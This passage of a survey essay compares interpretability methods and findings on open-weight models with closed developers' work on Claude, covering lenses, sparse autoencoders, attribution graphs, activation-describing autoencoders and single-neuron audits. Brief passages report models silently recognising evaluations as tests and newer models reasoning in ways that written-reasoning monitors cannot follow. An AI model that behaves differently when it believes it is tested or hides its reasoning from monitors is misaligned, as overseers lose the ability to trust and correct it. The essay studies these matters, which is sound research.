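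The makers fitted the lenses on only 25 prompts, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* lists a maximum prompt length of 128 tokens for V4-Flash. That leaves at most about 3,100 usable positions, and the model's heavily compressed attention has nothing to attend to in prompts that short. The lens may still read long texts well, but its makers would have to refit it on longer prompts to find out. On its *Jacobian Lens* page, Neuronpedia offers lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and asks for contributions for larger models.

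Hobbyists can work on V4-Flash too. Goedecke's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* describes a program with built-in steering that runs the model on a user's own machine. In May 2026, its steering could do little more than make answers longer or shorter, which a prompt can also do.

Smaller models with the new designs fill some of the gap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trained SAEs on a model with both expert routing and hybrid attention, then fitted probes for behavioural traits on the SAE features. One probe explained 79.5% of the variation in how the model handles risk, but steering along its direction had no effect. Another explained 79.2% of the variation in a different trait, and steering with it worked. Probe results on GLM-5 or K2.5 therefore also need a steering test.

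### Size, replication and missing records

Hardware requirements rise steeply for the largest open models. The July 2026 version of V4-Flash takes up 167 gigabytes, while Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. K3's weights alone would fill twenty H100s, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as K2.5. If the compute needed for recording grows in proportion, 3 billion tokens would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, or a day on those 64 accelerators. Renting them would cost a manageable sum, perhaps $5,000, but a group also needs access to a connected cluster of that size and people who can fix the software when it breaks.

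Researchers studying K3 would also need to make new decisions about what to record. K3 uses Attention Residuals, so copying Goodfire's procedure would capture only what one layer receives.

Few groups can therefore check each other's results. Researchers can't compare Goodfire's K2 Thinking features with anyone else's until Goodfire publishes them or somebody repeats the work. Outsiders can also lose access to tools. In February 2026, Goodfire withdrew the interface they had used to steer Llama 3.3 70B. The models also change. DeepSeek updated V4-Flash on 31 July, so two papers about "V4-Flash" may describe different weights, and a lens or SAE fitted to one version may be slightly wrong for the other.

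Open weights also don't show how a model developed during training, and developers of frontier-class models rarely publish their training data or intermediate snapshots. A researcher can find a feature in K3 but can't check which texts produced it or whether it appeared before or after reinforcement learning. In Pythia, researchers can investigate which texts produced a feature but not how it relates to reinforcement learning, because EleutherAI did not train Pythia that way. Researchers can study both questions in Olmo 3, but the largest Olmo 3 model is dense and has 32 billion parameters.

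The best open models are slightly behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the newest closed models. A lag of a few months matters little for studying how a model looks up a fact, but it matters more for studying behaviour that appears only above some level of ability, as evaluation awareness seems to.

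Even without a lag, K3 and Claude would have different training data and probably different attention mechanisms. Because of these differences, results from several open developers are more useful than results from a bigger model by one of them. For example, signs of test awareness in both GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which come from different companies, are a better reason to look for it in a closed model than a stronger signal in only one of them.

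## What have closed developers found inside their own models?

Outsiders can study only substitutes for closed models, but the developers can record any activation in their own models. Their published results are therefore the only direct test of whether findings from open models hold in closed ones. Most of these results come from Anthropic. Google DeepMind has published results from probes on Gemini, though Google's public interpretability tools mostly cover its open Gemma models. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024.

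Developers did not initially know whether SAEs would work on large models. According to Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers had previously applied them only to relatively small models, including a one-layer Anthropic model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs still produced interpretable features, some of which responded to images as well as text.

### Tracing a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

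An SAE shows which features are active but not how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which Anthropic had first tried on an 18-layer research model, as its companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. So Anthropic, too, began with a proxy. The method works as follows:

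1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features, keep Haiku's own attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original.
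3. They compute how much each feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, this is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t).

4. They keep the most influential features and group those with similar meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or swap groups of features in the real Haiku and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

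On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku's features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

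The team got a satisfying explanation from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. The method also can't explain why an attention head attends where it does, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the features for antonyms seemed to work mainly by changing where heads attended, which the graph couldn't show.

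### The Dallas question in an open model

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's internals, but *MicroLens* investigated the same question in an open model, Gemma 3 4B, using a different method. At the token "Dallas" in layer 21, the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that the J-lens reads as "Texas" and added a corresponding amount along the direction for "California". The top answer changed from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Across a larger set of such questions, swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time.

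The state was also readable at the last token, where the model produces its answer, but the model didn't use it there. A researcher who relied on the lens alone could easily have picked the wrong position.

Studies of different models from different developers, using different methods, agree on two-step recall, which is good evidence that it is a general mechanism. Kale and colleagues found a similar sequence in twelve open models, though their questions relied on facts given in the prompt instead of facts learned in training.

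### Other findings in Haiku

Several other results in Haiku have counterparts in earlier work.

| Result in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Related result elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Features for possible rhymes are active at the line break before a line of verse begins. Adding a different planned word made the line end in that word in 70% of cases, in a test on 25 poems. | Earlier researchers found no planning in small models and tentative signs of it in larger ones. |
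| Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Strengthening the features for known answers made Haiku invent a sport for an unknown man. | Ferrando and colleagues had used SAEs to find features for known and unknown names. |
| Much the same features handle a question about antonyms in English, French and Chinese. | Many researchers have found representations that languages share. |
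| Given a suggested answer, Haiku can work backwards and make up an intermediate value that fits it. | Cox and colleagues found that steered chat models invent facts to support an answer. |
| Line breaks and punctuation often hold important information. | Bick and colleagues found heads in open models that summarise each answer option at its line break. |

The planning result goes further than its counterpart. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks some of the features.

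The refusal results match the open-model finding less closely. The interventions in Haiku were consistent with the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in open models, but Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this direction represents harm in general rather than refusal. Across 200 harmful prompts, they found several dozen influential features in several loose groups, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than one direction. They add that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in earlier studies, so researchers may have to intervene at an earlier step in the process.

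They also found that dictionaries trained only on pre-training text contained very few refusal features. A public SAE trained on web text may therefore lack the features needed to study refusal.

### Describing the activations of newer Claude models

Anthropic has since moved towards tools that are quicker to use than attribution graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so the description has to contain what the second copy needs to rebuild h.

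The team applied this to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In checks before Opus 4.6's release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The team supported these cases with other methods. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 show similar signs of test awareness, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to one company's training.

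A fluent description can still be wrong, since the first copy might fill gaps with its own knowledge. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* that researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Their alternative method generates example texts that strongly activate a given direction, and anyone can check each text by running it through the model.

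They compared the two methods on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, using 334 steering vectors whose concepts they knew. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw each method's output and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time with the example texts, 92.8% with the natural language autoencoder and 85.3% with the J-lens, compared with 10% for random guessing. Anthropic's method therefore works on at least one open model from another developer, though the test is not fully independent because two of the seven researchers work at Anthropic.

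Not every method developed on closed models has worked as well on an open one. On GLM-5, a vector built by Anthropic's method for suppressing test awareness had about as much effect as the unrelated bookshelf vector.

Anthropic also recently found a set of representations in Claude, which it calls a global workspace, that hold information absent from Claude's output. The original work covered only Claude models, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues could read some content of this kind in Qwen3.6-27B. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes six experiments on open models, including mixtures of experts (MoE). An AI agent ran them almost autonomously and Elie disclaims expertise in the field, so the results are better treated as leads than as replications.

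System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, also contain relevant evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shows that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

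These findings concern behaviour rather than activations, but they bear on the evidence from Boppana and colleagues that DeepSeek-R1 relies on its written reasoning mainly for hard questions. If newer models can solve harder problems internally, R1 is probably a poor guide to when they need written reasoning.

### Two studies of single neurons

Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's neurons with features because they considered most neurons polysemantic. Two groups questioned that view in late 2026. Both studied open models, although Anthropic published one of the studies.

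In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number, which can be negative. If the gate is 2.9 and the second number is −2, a neuron with output vector w adds −5.8w to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore change the residual stream in either of two opposite directions, which researchers call its poles.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a dense model. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The 90% figure depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that come to detect neighbouring patterns. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and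 then "do it yourself". Cammarata reports similar results for models up to the size of Kimi K3, but says the details will come in later work.

The companion paper used a more explicit method on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is an MoE. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran three kinds of test:

1. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts that ran. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.
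2. They traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that clearly dominated.
3. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge used it to predict the neuron's activity. It told passages where the neuron was active from random text 95% of the time.

Comparison with random text is an easy test. A harder test simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

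Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted neurons by starting with what they add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responds both to a question about password cracking and to one about the Gospels. It promotes the word "John" both times, which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first case and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second.

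They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

The two groups agree that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought, and they partly agree on why. Cammarata describes a similar mistake with a neuron for the Titanic, which seemed to have unrelated jobs because the labelling tool ignored that "boat" often came next. But the figures of 90% and 1% can't confirm each other, because the first is a share of poles and the second a share of occasions, in different models. The John neuron might count as having two jobs if an auditor looked only at the text that activates it, although it adds a single concept.

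inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenges the claim that few neurons matter. The post's tests covered 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A neuron-level explanation of one prediction could therefore be far longer in a frontier model, even if every neuron in it were easy to describe.

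The post also tested whether the router makes expert neurons look more selective than they are. In two MoE models, grouping tokens by similarity instead of using the router made neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The probing study by Herbst and colleagues may have the same flaw. The test hasn't been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

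Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a circuit-tracing method on neurons. If the same is true of Claude, Anthropic may not need millions of replacement features to trace a circuit. Anthropic could repeat the experiments on Claude fairly easily, but it doesn't seem to have published any such result.

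### What a match leaves open

When a finding from Llama also holds in Claude, it holds despite every difference between the two models, but outsiders don't know what those differences are. Suppose Anthropic found that a new Claude model has the same refusal features as Llama. If the Claude model is a mixture-of-experts model with hybrid attention, the features appear despite both changes. If it is a dense model with softmax attention, the result is no evidence about whether they would appear with either change.

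The papers contain a few clues about architecture. Lindsey and colleagues reused Haiku's attention patterns, which suggests that Haiku has softmax attention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstructed residual stream activations from three Claude models, so each has something that Anthropic calls a residual stream. Neither clue rules out expert routing or reveals much about the newest models. Similarly, testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that some of the work in the Goodfire studies probably transfers to closed models, but outsiders have no way to check.

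Outsiders also can't rerun the experiments on Claude, try other prompts or see how often a method failed. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about their failures and describe their examples as a biased sample. Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for open models, so others can test the method but not the findings about Opus 4.6.

Developers could make their results much more useful without publishing a full architecture. They could report, for example, whether a finding held in both a dense and an MoE model trained on the same data. Large developers very likely train such pairs when they choose a design, and comparing them would separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.
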